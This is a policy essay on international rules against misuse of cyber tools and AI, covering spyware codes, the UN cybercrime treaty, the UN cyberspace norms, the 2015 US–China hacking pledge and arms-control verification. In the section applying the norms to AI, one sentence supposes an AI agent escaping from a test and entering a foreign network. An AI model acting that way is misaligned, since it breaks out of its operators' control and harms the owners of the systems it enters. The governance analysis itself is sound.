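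Campaigners had wanted more. In *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026), Natalia Krapiva of the digital rights group Access Now said civil society had asked for mandatory kill switches that would let a seller disable its product. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a think tank, said there was no clear way to track what countries were doing to carry out their promises. Others want to abandon voluntary rules, and *Tackling Spyware Abuse* (Amirfar, 2026) calls for a binding and enforceable framework.

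Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN special rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism, makes a more basic criticism, arguing that the Pall Mall Process encourages spyware use by treating it as something governments may do responsibly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Pall Mall Process to Define Responsible Commercial Cyber Intrusion* reports that Britain's cyber agency regards these tools as essential to many countries' work against serious crime. Alexandra Paulus of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs is more hopeful about the process. She argues that a small group of like-minded states working on a narrow problem can get further than the large, fruitless initiatives of the past, and she credits the drafting of the code with starting new debates inside governments.

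Even these friendly governments have agreed on less than the code's text suggests. Paulus says there is much debate about what each of its criteria means in practice. According to the French Foreign Ministry, the industry guidelines do not call into question uses that states themselves consider legitimate. The government using the spyware therefore usually decides whether that use is responsible.

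### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

Russia first proposed a UN cybercrime treaty in 2017 as an alternative to the Budapest Convention, a European-led treaty that now has 81 parties. The UN General Assembly adopted the resulting treaty in December 2024. In October 2025, 72 countries signed it in Hanoi, including Russia, China, Iran, North Korea, Britain and France, according to Just Security's *The Promise and Peril of the U.N. Convention Against Cybercrime*. By 4 December 2026 it had 96 signatories. But only three countries had ratified it, as Propp (2026) noted in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, and it takes effect only after 40 ratify. The United States has not signed.

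The Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025) sets out acts that countries joining the convention must make crimes under their own laws. It begins with hacking: entering a computer system "without right", intercepting private data, damaging data and seriously disrupting a system. It then covers computer forgery and fraud, child sexual abuse material, the grooming of children, and the sharing of intimate images without consent, which no earlier treaty had made an offence.

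The drafters avoided Wassenaar's mistake by considering both the tool's purpose and the seller's intent. Selling a hacking program is a crime only if its main purpose is to break into, spy on or damage computer systems and the seller intends someone to use it that way. The treaty also exempts authorised testing. A company that publishes the weights of a general-purpose AI model would almost certainly not commit this offence, while someone who retrained the model for break-ins and sold it to a gang probably would. Security researchers still have some reason to worry, because probing a company's website uninvited may count as entering it without right, and each country can choose whether to require dishonest intent as well.

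Most of the offences apply to AI without mentioning it. For example, a criminal who clones a voice to trick someone into sending money commits fraud by deception. The clause on intimate images fits less well because it covers recordings that were private at the time. On a plain reading, it excludes faked nude pictures, which AI has made easy to produce, because they don't record a private moment. The clause on child abuse material fits better because it includes simulated sexual activity, though countries may limit the offence to material showing an existing person.

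Critics who say the treaty can serve repression object mostly to its rules on sharing evidence. Countries are to help each other gather electronic evidence of serious crimes, whether or not a computer was involved, and the treaty defines a serious crime as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A government that punishes insults to the president with five years in prison could therefore ask another country for a critic's messages. Human rights groups and technology companies warned that governments would present such requests as ordinary police work. FDD's *The UN Cybercrime Treaty* (2025), from a hawkish Washington think tank, calls the treaty a "Trojan horse". The Atlantic Council's *The UN finally advances a convention on cybercrime* describes a further worry among businesses, that governments could force people with the right skills to break security systems.

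The treaty's defenders answer that countries can refuse requests that discriminate on grounds such as political opinion, and that nothing in the treaty permits the suppression of human rights. They expect it to bring more countries into a network that police can use at any hour to request help. They can also point out that Russia wanted offences of extremism, subversion and discrediting the authorities, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'*, but the treaty covers hacking and fraud instead. Just Security gives most of the credit for this to a coalition of democracies.

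This is a fair answer on the list of crimes but a weaker one on evidence, because the right to refuse protects a dissident only if the country receiving the request chooses to use it. A democracy probably would, but the dissident's data may be held in a country allied with the government making the request.

The list may also grow, as states will discuss in January 2027 whether to negotiate a supplementary protocol. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) compare the proposals so far in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* China would make it a crime to spread false information intentionally with AI. Russia's draft includes extremism, offences involving historical content, and a catch-all for other intentional unlawful acts that use computers and cause substantial harm. The European Union, Britain and New Zealand want proof of a gap in existing law before any crime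 is added. Norway opposes new offences where technology does not materially change the nature, scale or impact of the conduct. Faked intimate images would probably pass Norway's test, since AI lets a schoolchild make hundreds of them in an afternoon. An offence of spreading false information would give governments a new power over speech, whether or not it passed that test.

### Governments as misusers

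Some of the governments that are supposed to prevent misuse also carry it out. Iran, North Korea and Russia have all signed the cybercrime convention, but Iranian state-backed hackers have used language models to write phishing messages, and North Korean operatives have used AI to get jobs at Western companies and then to do the work. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team found malware that used a language model to generate commands during an attack. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* attributes the malware to a group backed by Russia.

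The problem extends beyond America's rivals. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political freedom, has identified 48 governments that pursue dissidents abroad, and at least 19 of them use commercial spyware. Participants in the Pall Mall Process have complained that Britain and France want to restrict other countries' access to these tools while promoting their own spyware industries. The process also exempts tools that governments build for themselves, which favours countries rich enough to build them.

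Some of this is hypocrisy, but a government may sincerely believe that spyware is dangerous in general and that its own intelligence service needs it. Paulus thinks governments with smaller military and intelligence budgets are especially unlikely to accept any accountability for how they use these products, because they cannot easily replace the products. The UN's voluntary norms for state behaviour in cyberspace do not settle the matter. *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), a study from the European think tank Interface, finds that such frameworks are often not clear enough.

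If AI developers accept each government's definition of misuse, they may end up helping a government that calls its critics extremists. If they write their own definition instead, a private company decides what an elected government may do with a powerful technology, and voters have no say. A company's own definition is easier to defend when the government is a dictatorship, but a company that sells in a hundred countries would have to decide which governments are dictatorships.

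### A narrow core

Governments could set aside the disputed cases and begin with acts that hardly any state defends in public. Biological weapons are the obvious candidate, because a treaty has banned them since 1975. The list could also include attacks on hospitals, which the laws of war prohibit, and child abuse material, since countries as hostile to each other as Russia and Britain have accepted the cybercrime convention's clause on it. A short list like this would be exact enough for developers to train their models on. Rivals could agree to it without giving up espionage, and for different reasons, as Finnemore and Hollis found with the disclosure of software flaws.

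Such an agreement would still need enforcement. Just Security reports that Russian-speaking ransomware gangs, which lock victims' computers and demand payment, have targeted hospitals from a safe haven in Russia. But once a government has called an act a crime, others can at least hold it to that position.

The main argument against a narrow core is that it leaves out the most common harms, such as fraud, blackmail and faked intimate images. A developer could keep every promise on the short list while criminals used its products to steal from thousands of people a day. The list might also make things worse if companies and governments came to treat anything not on it as permitted.

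The cybercrime convention suggests that the core could be wider than its advocates assume. States adopted the text by consensus, and it criminalises fraud and hacking, which account for a large share of everyday misuse. Negotiators struggled to agree on speech offences, and the treaty does little to restrain governments' own conduct. The second premise therefore holds fairly well for private criminals and poorly for states. States agree about romance scams but not about a government that uses AI to track every dissident in the country, so their agreement has little to do with how serious the harm is.

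## The United Nations norms for state behaviour in cyberspace

The third premise is that stated expectations change conduct. Governments may agree on what counts as misuse and still carry on as before. For states, this premise has been tested longest at the United Nations, where diplomats have discussed for almost thirty years what governments may do to each other through computer networks. In 2015 a group of government experts wrote eleven voluntary norms of "responsible state behaviour". Several of the countries that helped write them still break into one another's networks.

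### From a Russian proposal to a permanent forum

Russia began the discussion in 1998 by proposing a binding agreement on cybersecurity. Other countries did not accept it, but the General Assembly warned in a resolution of its 1998–99 session that people could use information technology in ways that threaten international stability. Russia then suggested that a small group of government experts study the problem. James A. Lewis, an American security scholar who helped advise the 2015 group, writes in *UN Norms*, a March 2026 essay for the British defence institute RUSI, that the first group failed to agree in 2004 because the United States objected.

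In 2010 another group of experts found that states lacked a shared understanding of norms for state behaviour in cyberspace and ought to discuss them. In 2013 the experts concluded that international law applies in cyberspace. Experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia, China, Britain and Israel, then wrote the eleven norms, and the General Assembly called, without a vote, on every member state to follow their report.

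Countries outside the expert groups also wanted a say. From 2019 to 2021 the UN ran two sets of talks, one among experts from 25 countries and the other in an open-ended working group that any member state could join. The experts wrote guidance on each norm, while the working group asked governments to survey their efforts to implement the norms. A second open-ended working group met from 2021 to 2025. Delegations spoke about norms more than 800 times in its eleven sessions (Kastelic, 2026, *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*). The European Union and Russia spoke most often, 22 times each. The group adopted its final report in July 2025, but Lewis thinks it added little, which leaves the 2015 agreement as the furthest states have got.

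The second working group did create a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism. It holds a plenary every year, and states will review its work every five years, according to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*. The first plenary took place in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. The Mechanism has two smaller thematic groups, one on new threats to critical infrastructure and the other on helping countries build basic defences. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, has scheduled their first meetings for 7 to 11 December 2026.

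### The eleven norms

The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field* (2015) contains the original text. In plain words, the experts recommended that states:

1. cooperate to make information technology more secure and to prevent harmful practices;
2. consider all the relevant information after an incident, including how hard it is to know who was responsible;
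3. not knowingly let anyone use their territory to commit internationally wrongful acts by computer;
4. exchange information, help each other, and prosecute terrorists and criminals who use these technologies;
5. respect human rights online, including privacy and freedom of expression;
6. not intentionally damage critical infrastructure, or disrupt its services to the public, in breach of international law, and not knowingly support others who do;
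7. protect their own critical infrastructure;
8. respond when another state asks for help because its critical infrastructure is under attack, or asks them to stop an attack coming from their territory;
9. take reasonable steps to keep the supply chain for technology secure, and try to prevent the spread of malicious tools and hidden functions;
10. encourage people to report security flaws responsibly, and share the remedies;
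11. not attack another state's computer emergency response teams, or use their own teams to attack anyone.

Only the norms on critical infrastructure and emergency response teams directly forbid a government to attack something. Most of the others call for cooperation or domestic measures, which a government can carry out without giving up any of its own hacking. As Downs, Rocke and Barsoom pointed out about treaties, states can easily comply with an agreement that requires little of them. The norm on critical infrastructure is a better test of compliance because it forbids something that an army or intelligence service might badly want to do.

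### What the infrastructure norm forbids

This norm covers both what a state's own agencies do and operations by others that the state knowingly supports. If an intelligence service pays a criminal gang to shut down a foreign hospital's computers, the government has broken the norm, just as it would have if its own officers had done it. If the government only tolerates the gang, the norm on the use of territory is more relevant.

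The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021) says that a government that learns its territory is being used for internationally wrongful cyber activity should take reasonable steps, within its capacity, to end it. It adds that governments need not monitor everything that happens on their networks. States still disagree about whether acting is a legal duty, as the Netherlands believes, or a voluntary expectation, as Israel and Portugal hold.

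Each state decides which of its infrastructure is critical. The experts gave energy, water, health care, education, finance, transport, telecommunications and elections as examples, and added that they did not condone attacks on anything they had left out. This flexibility probably made the norm easier to accept, but an attacker has no agreed list to consult, and a government can call almost anything critical after an attack.

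The norm covers damage and disruption, and a spy who copies the plans of a power station causes neither. An intruder might also hide malware in the station's control system for use in a future war, a practice security officials call pre-positioning. On a literal reading, the norm does not forbid this until someone activates the malware. Lewis suggests a new norm under which states would refrain from pre-positioning in peacetime, but admits that "peacetime" is itself open to interpretation.

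The largest exception is the phrase "contrary to its obligations under international law". Just Security reported in 2015 that the United States had proposed the norm as a rule for peacetime. The adopted text doesn't mention peacetime and defers to international law, which permits some attacks on infrastructure in wartime. An army that disables a power station supplying an enemy base may therefore be acting within the norm. The experts also wrote that the norms do not seek to limit otherwise lawful actions.

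Taken literally, the norm forbids only what the law already forbids. This matters more because states do not agree on the law. The working group could agree only to reaffirm general principles such as sovereignty and the ban on the use of force. A government that considers its operation lawful will also consider it consistent with the norm. The norm still adds a specific example that both sides in a dispute have accepted.

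### How so many states agreed

Much of the agreement came from repeating old wording. RUSI's *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later*, a 2025 collection of comments by experts who followed the talks, describes UN diplomacy as building a system of references, in which a term gains weight each time another resolution uses it. For example, the line that states could develop additional norms over time appears in the 2015, 2021 and 2025 reports. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report* criticised the 2015 text for taking much of its content from the previous report. But repetition lets a government sign a new document knowing that it has already accepted most of the content.

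Ideas also spread from small forums to large ones. Twenty experts wrote the norms that 193 states now use, and a checklist by the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) helped shape a draft for the whole UN. A few months after Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process on commercial hacking tools, the working group mentioned the trade in such tools in its 2024 annual report. Events also influenced the working group. In 2022 a ransomware attack crippled ministries in Costa Rica, which declared a national emergency, and the following year the group listed ransomware among the threats to international security.

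The most practical result is a directory of people whom governments can contact during a serious incident. The 2015 experts recommended it so that officials would know whom to call before a misunderstanding became a crisis. It opened nine years later, on 9 May 2024. According to the *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025), UN staff test it every six months by sending each contact a message, and states rehearsed its use in March 2025. The directory is useful even between governments that distrust each other, because a state can reply to a message without admitting anything.

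*Cross-sectional analysis and conclusions* (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026) gives much of the credit for the later agreements to the working group's chair, Burhan Gafoor, who moved in small steps and sent delegations questions to answer before each session. Some governments also worked quietly to find compromises between the opposing camps. Deadlines may also have helped. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* argues that the approaching end of each session forced states to agree on a text, and that a permanent body will need another source of urgency.

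States also reached agreement by leaving out the issues that divided them. Lewis names crime, espionage and warfare as the major problems of cybersecurity, and none of them was really open to negotiation. Another part of the UN handles cybercrime. Negotiators routinely exclude espionage, and they discussed offensive operations only in general terms because no major power is willing to give them up. These omissions help explain how the United States, Russia and China could all accept the norms in 2015, but they also mean that negotiators avoided many of the activities that most needed restraint.

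### Old norms, new norms and a treaty

The longest dispute in the working group was over whether to put the existing norms into practice or write new rules. Countries including the United States, Britain, Japan and most European states argued that the eleven norms were enough and that the problem was poor compliance. Russia, Iran, Cuba and Nicaragua replied that voluntary norms could not keep the peace. Cuba and Iran also questioned the legitimacy of norms written by a small group. Russia added that voluntary norms mainly benefit countries with advanced technology. Russia and several allies proposed a binding convention.

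A treaty that states ignored would achieve little more than voluntary norms they ignored, and nobody has agreed on a way to verify compliance with either. But a country that cannot retaliate has good reason to want more than a voluntary promise. Lewis believes Russia originally wanted a treaty to restrain the United States in a field where Russia was far behind, and that it would also use one to restrict speech. Russia did propose a norm against "hostile information campaigns" by foreign media companies, which a government could easily apply to critical journalism.

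Several other proposals for new norms failed to win consensus. China wanted states to commit not to spread offensive cyber technology. Iran wanted governments held responsible for the conduct of their companies and online platforms abroad, and El Salvador wanted better protection for people who break into systems in good faith to find flaws. South Africa, Egypt, Brazil, Singapore and China said that states could develop new norms while carrying out the old ones, and the working group accepted this position in 2022. Few governments changed their positions. NAMIB, a Russian information security association, reported in *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) that the Russian delegation was still pressing for legally binding agreements at the Global Mechanism's first plenary in July 2026.

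The dispute also held up a voluntary checklist of practical steps for following the norms. States asked Gafoor to draft it in 2023, and he delivered it in 2024. Lewis thought it set a low standard, with steps as basic as acknowledging receipt of a message. Many countries supported it, but Cuba and Iran opposed it, and Russia, Egypt and the United States had reservations. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center explains in the RUSI collection that negotiators left it out of the 2025 report as part of a compromise over the wording on new norms. After ten years, states had still not formally agreed on a list of steps for following norms they all said they accepted. The Global Mechanism is to continue work on the checklist.

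### Who may be in the room

Governments also disagree about whether outside experts should attend. Companies own much of the infrastructure that states want to protect, and they often see attacks first. Lewis recalls a 2013 dinner that a large American technology company hosted for the UN negotiators. When the host invited them to speak, nobody did, and the dinner ended soon after. He thinks such silence is unlikely now but that the basic objections remain.

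Under the working group's rules, a single government could exclude an organisation without giving a reason, unless the UN's Economic and Social Council had already accredited it. Canada and Chile led a group of countries that wanted more openness, but they won only small changes, such as informal talks between the chair and the objecting government. The veto carried over to the Global Mechanism, and by July 2026 governments had again objected to several organisations. According to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, some delegations protested that this deprived them of expertise, while others replied that the agreed rules permit objections and help keep the discussions from becoming politicised.

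Lewis does not think wider participation would necessarily help. He argues that two major cyber powers will not negotiate seriously if companies and campaigners are present, and that countries with advanced capabilities don't want to discuss them in front of outsiders. He may be right about negotiations over weapons, but he is less convincing on the supply chain or the reporting of software flaws, where governments can do little without the companies that make the software.

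### Did governments behave differently?

Some evidence suggests that the norms have had an effect. When France first publicly blamed another state for a cyberattack, it cited violations of the norms, and Czechia has done the same. Citing the norms gives an accusation more force, because the accused government can't easily dismiss a standard it has accepted. Governments have also used the norms at home. South Korea and Ghana said a survey of how they were carrying out the norms had helped them make policy, and Russia submitted a review of how well its laws complied.

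The norms can also help an accused government. Under them, states should consider how hard it is to identify an attacker, and the 2021 experts added that accusations should be substantiated. Russia has since argued that accusers must supply indisputable technical proof, a much higher standard that governments relying on secret intelligence could seldom meet in public.

All this shows that governments discuss the norms and organise around them, but not that any government gave up an operation. In July 2025, around the time the working group finished, Microsoft reported that Chinese state-linked groups and others had exploited a flaw in its SharePoint software to break into hundreds of organisations. One was the American agency responsible for nuclear weapons. Many delegations, including those of Ukraine, Poland and the European Union, pointed to cyberattacks during armed conflicts as evidence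 that states were ignoring the norms. Lewis considers violations of sovereignty in cyberspace so routine that governments have become used to them.

On 17 February 2025, the American delegation to the working group condemned China for widespread pre-positioning in the networks that run critical infrastructure in the United States and elsewhere. It said China meant to deter American action and cause panic by threatening to deprive civilians of essential services. China asked for a right of reply and challenged the United States to promise the world that it had never done the same.

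In its reply, China treated pre-positioning as shameful rather than as ordinary statecraft, and made the same charge against its accuser. Finnemore and Sikkink saw a similar sign that states recognised a norm when American officials felt they had to explain why they still used land mines. However, neither government offered to remove anything from the other's networks. In the game with two developers, a player restrains itself only if it is confident that its rival will. A country that finds foreign malware in its power grid has less of that confidence, even if nobody activates the malware or breaks the text of the norm.

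States have more often gained access to infrastructure than destroyed it, but this does not show that the norm has worked, because fear of the consequences could produce the same restraint. A government with malware in an enemy's grid has good reasons to wait, since using it would reveal the access, invite retaliation and perhaps start a war.

Better records would help only a little. Governments don't disclose the operations they decide against, and they keep many of the ones they carry out secret. Even a complete count of attacks since 2015 would be weak evidence of how many there would have been without the norms. There is also no comparison group, since the General Assembly recommended the norms to every country at once. The strongest evidence would be a record of officials cancelling a useful operation because it would have broken a norm. A few such cases may exist in classified files,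 but there are none in the public record of the UN talks.

Evidence about laws and institutions is easier to gather, because a researcher can check whether a country has an emergency response team or a law on reporting software flaws. These measures may prevent many attacks, including those by criminals, even if the norms never stop an intelligence service from targeting a foreign power grid. Pawlak (2026), in *A UN Effect?*, studies how the European Union carries out the norms, and starts from the view that their effect depends mostly on what governments do after agreeing to them.

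For states, then, the third premise has some support where the expected conduct requires little of the government or benefits it, but very little where a norm would require a major power to give up an advantage it wants. Many diplomats hoped for more, though this result does not show that the talks were pointless. Lewis, who harshly criticizes the lack of accountability, still expects norms to provide a framework for stability in the long term.

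### Applying the norms to AI

The eleven norms predate today's AI models, but states noted in the 2025 report that large language models had made malicious activity easier, including through AI-generated malware and deepfakes. They also called for protecting AI systems and their training data. At the July 2026 plenary, France, Japan and Brazil were among those worried that AI speeds up attacks and lets less skilled people carry them out. Some delegations warned against duplicating the UN's other work on AI.

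Two countries proposed norms on AI while the working group was still meeting, but neither proposal won consensus. South Africa wanted a norm to protect against both AI-powered cyber operations and attacks on AI systems. Bangladesh proposed that states ensure that AI built into information systems on their territory is transparent, accountable and unbiased. The South African proposal is much closer to preventing misuse. Bangladesh's norm would cover a bank's biased lending software, but a criminal's hacking tool might meet most of its requirements if the tool were unbiased and well documented.

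*From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026), a UNIDIR study published in September, examines lessons from the cyber talks on cooperation, accountability and building confidence for future discussions of military AI. States held their first informal UN exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026. *AI in the Military Domain*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2026), describes a chance to bring scattered initiatives together in one forum, but says this is likely to be difficult because great powers are reluctant to make norms jointly.

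Some of the norms already cover AI. A state that uses an AI agent to shut down a foreign hospital breaks the infrastructure norm just as it would with human hackers, because the norm concerns the damage rather than the tool. The norm on territory could apply to a government that knows a company within its borders is renting AI agents to people who attack foreign infrastructure for another state. If an AI agent escaped from a test and entered a foreign network, a quick message through the contact directory might keep the victim from mistaking the accident for an attack.

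The norm against spreading malicious tools is harder to apply because general-purpose models are dual-use. States would have to decide whether publishing a model's weights counts as spreading a malicious tool, and the Wassenaar dispute suggests that a broad definition could cause serious problems. UNIDIR's *The evolving road from dial ups to qubits* similarly argues that the governance of AI in cyber operations does not clearly fit the UN's existing framework.

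The analogy with cyberspace is weakest in treating states as the main actors. The UN norms apply to governments, which control their own hackers, but companies train most frontier models and decide whether to release them. A state can pass laws requiring companies to follow its commitments, as it can for software makers. But a forum in which one government can exclude an expert organisation without explanation is poorly suited to writing detailed rules for testing models.

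Speed is another difference. The UN took 17 years to get from Russia's first proposal to the eleven norms, and nine more to open the contact directory. AISI's hacking tests went from a small, weakly defended network to its hardest one in less than a year, so a precisely worded norm for AI could be out of date before the next annual plenary.

Norms may be easier to agree on for AI than for cyberspace in one respect, because fewer countries are involved. Perhaps fifty have offensive cyber capabilities, by Lewis's estimate, while far fewer can build frontier models. Those few could agree among themselves before seeking wider support, as the twenty countries did in 2015. They would still have to include the United States and China, whose delegations could not agree in February 2025 to leave each other's infrastructure alone.

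## Detecting and answering broken promises between states

On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal business secrets. This agreement between rival powers is a good test of the fourth premise, that others can see broken promises and respond to them, because it covered a specific kind of hacking and a private security company was already counting Chinese break-ins.

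### The promise of September 2015

The White House's *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015) records the two countries' agreement that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Under this wording, a government may still spy for military or diplomatic reasons, and it may steal a company's designs for its own army. It also keeps its promise if it doesn't know about the hackers on its territory.

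The two governments also agreed to set up a hotline and to hold high-level talks on cybercrime twice a year. The talks were supposed to review how quickly and well each side answered the other's requests for help. The agreement gave nobody the power to carry out inspections or to rule on an alleged breach.

At his press conference with Xi (Obama administration, *The President’s News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015), Obama said the question now was "are words followed by actions?" He added that he could still impose sanctions on hackers. According to Obama, Xi had said he could not guarantee the behaviour of every one of 1.3 billion people. Obama also said that the United States did not engage in this kind of espionage anyway, which would mean that only China was giving anything up.

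### What FireEye counted

FireEye, an American security company, had been following 72 groups that it suspected of working in China or for Chinese interests. Its report *Redline Drawn* (2016) records 262 compromises, meaning successful remote entries into a victim's network, from early 2013 to mid-2016. Of these, 182 affected American organisations and 80 affected organisations in 25 other countries.

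The monthly number of Chinese cyberattacks peaked at just over 70 in September 2013 and had fallen to about 10 by the start of September 2015, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016). At least six sevenths of the fall therefore came before Obama and Xi made their agreement. FireEye dates the start of the real decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. It also saw a further dip just before Xi's visit, and suggests that somebody may have arranged the dip to avoid bad publicity.

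The hacking continued. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan, including semiconductor firms, an American healthcare organisation and an aerospace company. In several of these cases, FireEye saw no data leave the network.

These figures are only a rough guide to whether China kept its promise. FireEye counted intrusions of every kind, against governments as well as companies, while the promise covered only theft for commercial advantage. FireEye often could not tell whether an intrusion was for that purpose. Files on navigation technology, for example, are useful to both an air force and an aircraft manufacturer, so an investigator would have to find out who ended up using them.

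FireEye could also see only part of what was happening, mostly through its own customers. But the heads of the National Security Agency and the CIA reported a decline in Chinese activity the same year, and they presumably had other evidence. FireEye had no commercial reason to welcome the decline. When it announced in August 2016 that it would lay off about a tenth of its staff, its executives blamed the drop.

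### Why the intrusions fell

American officials gave much of the credit for the decline to American pressure. The Justice Department indicted five Chinese officers in May 2014, just before the decline began. Obama authorised sanctions on foreign hackers in April 2015, and by September newspapers were reporting that he was preparing to use them against China. The threat of sanctions came too late to have started the decline, but it may help explain why Xi made the promise.

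Xi also had his own reasons to keep to the agreement. After taking power in 2012, he began bringing the army's hackers under central control and punishing officers who used state resources for private gain. Some hacking units may have been selling their services privately. For example, the 2014 indictment alleges that a state-owned company hired one army unit to build a secret database of business intelligence. James A. Lewis, who later wrote the critical history of the UN norms for RUSI, said in MIT Technology Review that China was keeping to the agreement because it wanted to modernise its army and reduce corruption.

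*U.S. Attribution of China's Cyber-Theft Aids Xi's Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts* (Goldsmith 2016) combines the two explanations. When American officials and companies published evidence about the hackers, they also informed China's leaders, some of whom may not have known what army units were doing. On this account, Washington helped Xi discipline his own forces much more than it coerced him. Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, had been sceptical of the agreement. His explanation is probably the best one, because it fits the early start of the decline and the light American penalties. But it assumes that much of the hacking was unauthorised, which is hard to establish from outside China.

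The hackers may also have become harder to catch. Greg Austin, a specialist in Chinese cyber policy, thinks they moved from collecting everything they could to choosing their targets more carefully. Porter (2017), who was chief intelligence strategist at FireEye, accepts in *Private Sector Cyber Intelligence Could Be Key to Workable Cyber Arms Control* that the company could have missed stealthier groups or thefts from foreign subsidiaries. But more than half of the Fortune 500 were FireEye customers, and Porter considers it almost certain that some victim or security company would have noticed if theft had continued on the old scale.

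Porter also gives the agreement more credit than FireEye did a year earlier, saying that the theft of American intellectual property declined steadily before the agreement and dropped rapidly after it. Porter's best evidence is an internal FireEye study, which found that Chinese groups targeted companies that do genetic research far less after September 2015. The study covered only one industry and was not public, but it suggests that the promise had some effect.

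Some of the hackers switched to targets in other countries. One group that had broken into several American organisations apparently stopped attacking them after 2014, then used American servers to attack organisations in Taiwan, India and Japan.

### The accusations of breach

In the spring of 2018 the office of the US Trade Representative claimed that China had violated its 2015 hacking agreement with the United States, in a report that helped to justify tariffs on Chinese goods. CyberScoop's *Trump administration says China broke Obama-Xi hacking agreement* quoted an observer who said that earlier American statements had accused China only of exploiting a grey area. Yet Mitchell (2018) reported in *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage* that in July the State Department was still "monitoring" China's compliance and was open to further talks.

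That December the Justice Department charged two men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, with hacking in association with China's Ministry of State Security. They allegedly broke into firms that store and manage other companies' data, and reached those firms' clients in at least a dozen countries. In *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, Rosenstein said the hacking violated the 2015 commitment. Britain accused China of breaking similar promises to Britain and the G20, according to The Jakarta Post's *US indicts Chinese govt hackers over attacks in 12 countries* (2018).

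The promise covers only theft meant to help Chinese companies, so Rosenstein had to show that the thieves had this aim. He pointed out that many of the victims worked in industries that China's "Made in China 2025" plan had chosen for growth. This suggests a commercial motive, but an army might want secrets from several of the same industries. The charges were also unproven, and the defendants were unlikely ever to appear in an American court. The agreement had not created a neutral body to hear both sides.

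The United States had responded with tariffs, but these also addressed other complaints about Chinese trade. China could not have expected to end them just by stopping its hacking, so they were a poor way to enforce this promise.

### The biological and chemical weapons treaties

Arms control has a longer record of broken promises. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares several security agreements for lessons that might help in designing AI agreements. Two of them each ban a whole class of weapons but check compliance differently.

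The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Its members share information voluntarily and are supposed to consult each other if they suspect a breach. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly developed biological weapons on a large scale, until defectors revealed the programme. A clue had come in 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and no foreign inspector had the right to investigate. Another member could have complained to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

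Inspections would have been difficult in any case, because a vaccine factory uses much of the same equipment as a weapons factory, and a laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from a tiny sample. Inspections can also expose commercial secrets, which is why the United States rejected one proposed method of verification.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, must declare their chemical weapons and relevant factories. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has 193 member states, sends inspectors to check the declarations and watch members destroy their stocks. It can also investigate an alleged attack, or inspect a suspicious site when another member asks it to.

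Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up the stockpile it had declared, but it kept using chemical weapons. In 2020 OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in 2017. In 2021 the other members suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation, including its vote, which was a late and mild penalty for using nerve gas.

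Neither treaty stopped a determined government, but the OPCW's findings gave other countries evidence they could act on without relying on one rival's secret intelligence. Syria's violations were also easier to detect because it dropped its weapons on towns, where there were victims and witnesses. The Soviet Union kept its weapons in laboratories, so even a good inspectorate might have missed the programme for years.

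A country has little reason to keep passing inspections if it is punished whatever the inspectors find. This happened with Iran's nuclear program. In 2002 an exiled opposition group exposed secret nuclear work in Iran. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then sent inspectors, found that Iran had broken its obligations and reported the breach to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. After long negotiations Iran accepted strict limits and extensive inspections in 2015. The United States left that deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran kept complying at first, as the IAEA confirmed, but complied less and less as the sanctions tightened.

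A country can also stop admitting inspectors. Russia stopped American inspections under New START, a treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear weapons, in August 2022, and suspended its participation the following February because of Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads and missiles, but each found it much harder to confirm that the other was doing so.

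### What makes a promise checkable

These cases suggest that a promise is easier to check when outsiders can see the conduct, there are objects to count, inspectors have access, someone independent monitors compliance, and the parties have agreed in advance what will happen after a breach.

| | US–China promise of 2015 | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
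| Visible conduct | Intrusions often, their purpose rarely | Rarely, unless a weapon is used or leaks | Attacks usually, secret production less so |
| Countable objects | None | Few, because stocks can be regrown | Munitions, chemicals and factories |
| Access | None | None by right | Routine and special inspections |
| Independent observer | Security companies, informally | None | The OPCW |
| Prepared response | Talks and a hotline | Consultation or a complaint to the Security Council | Suspension of rights or referral to the UN |

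In the payoff example with two developers, inspectors raise the chance of detection, but that doesn't help if nobody intends to impose the penalty. The IAEA, for instance, can report a violation but must leave the punishment to others.

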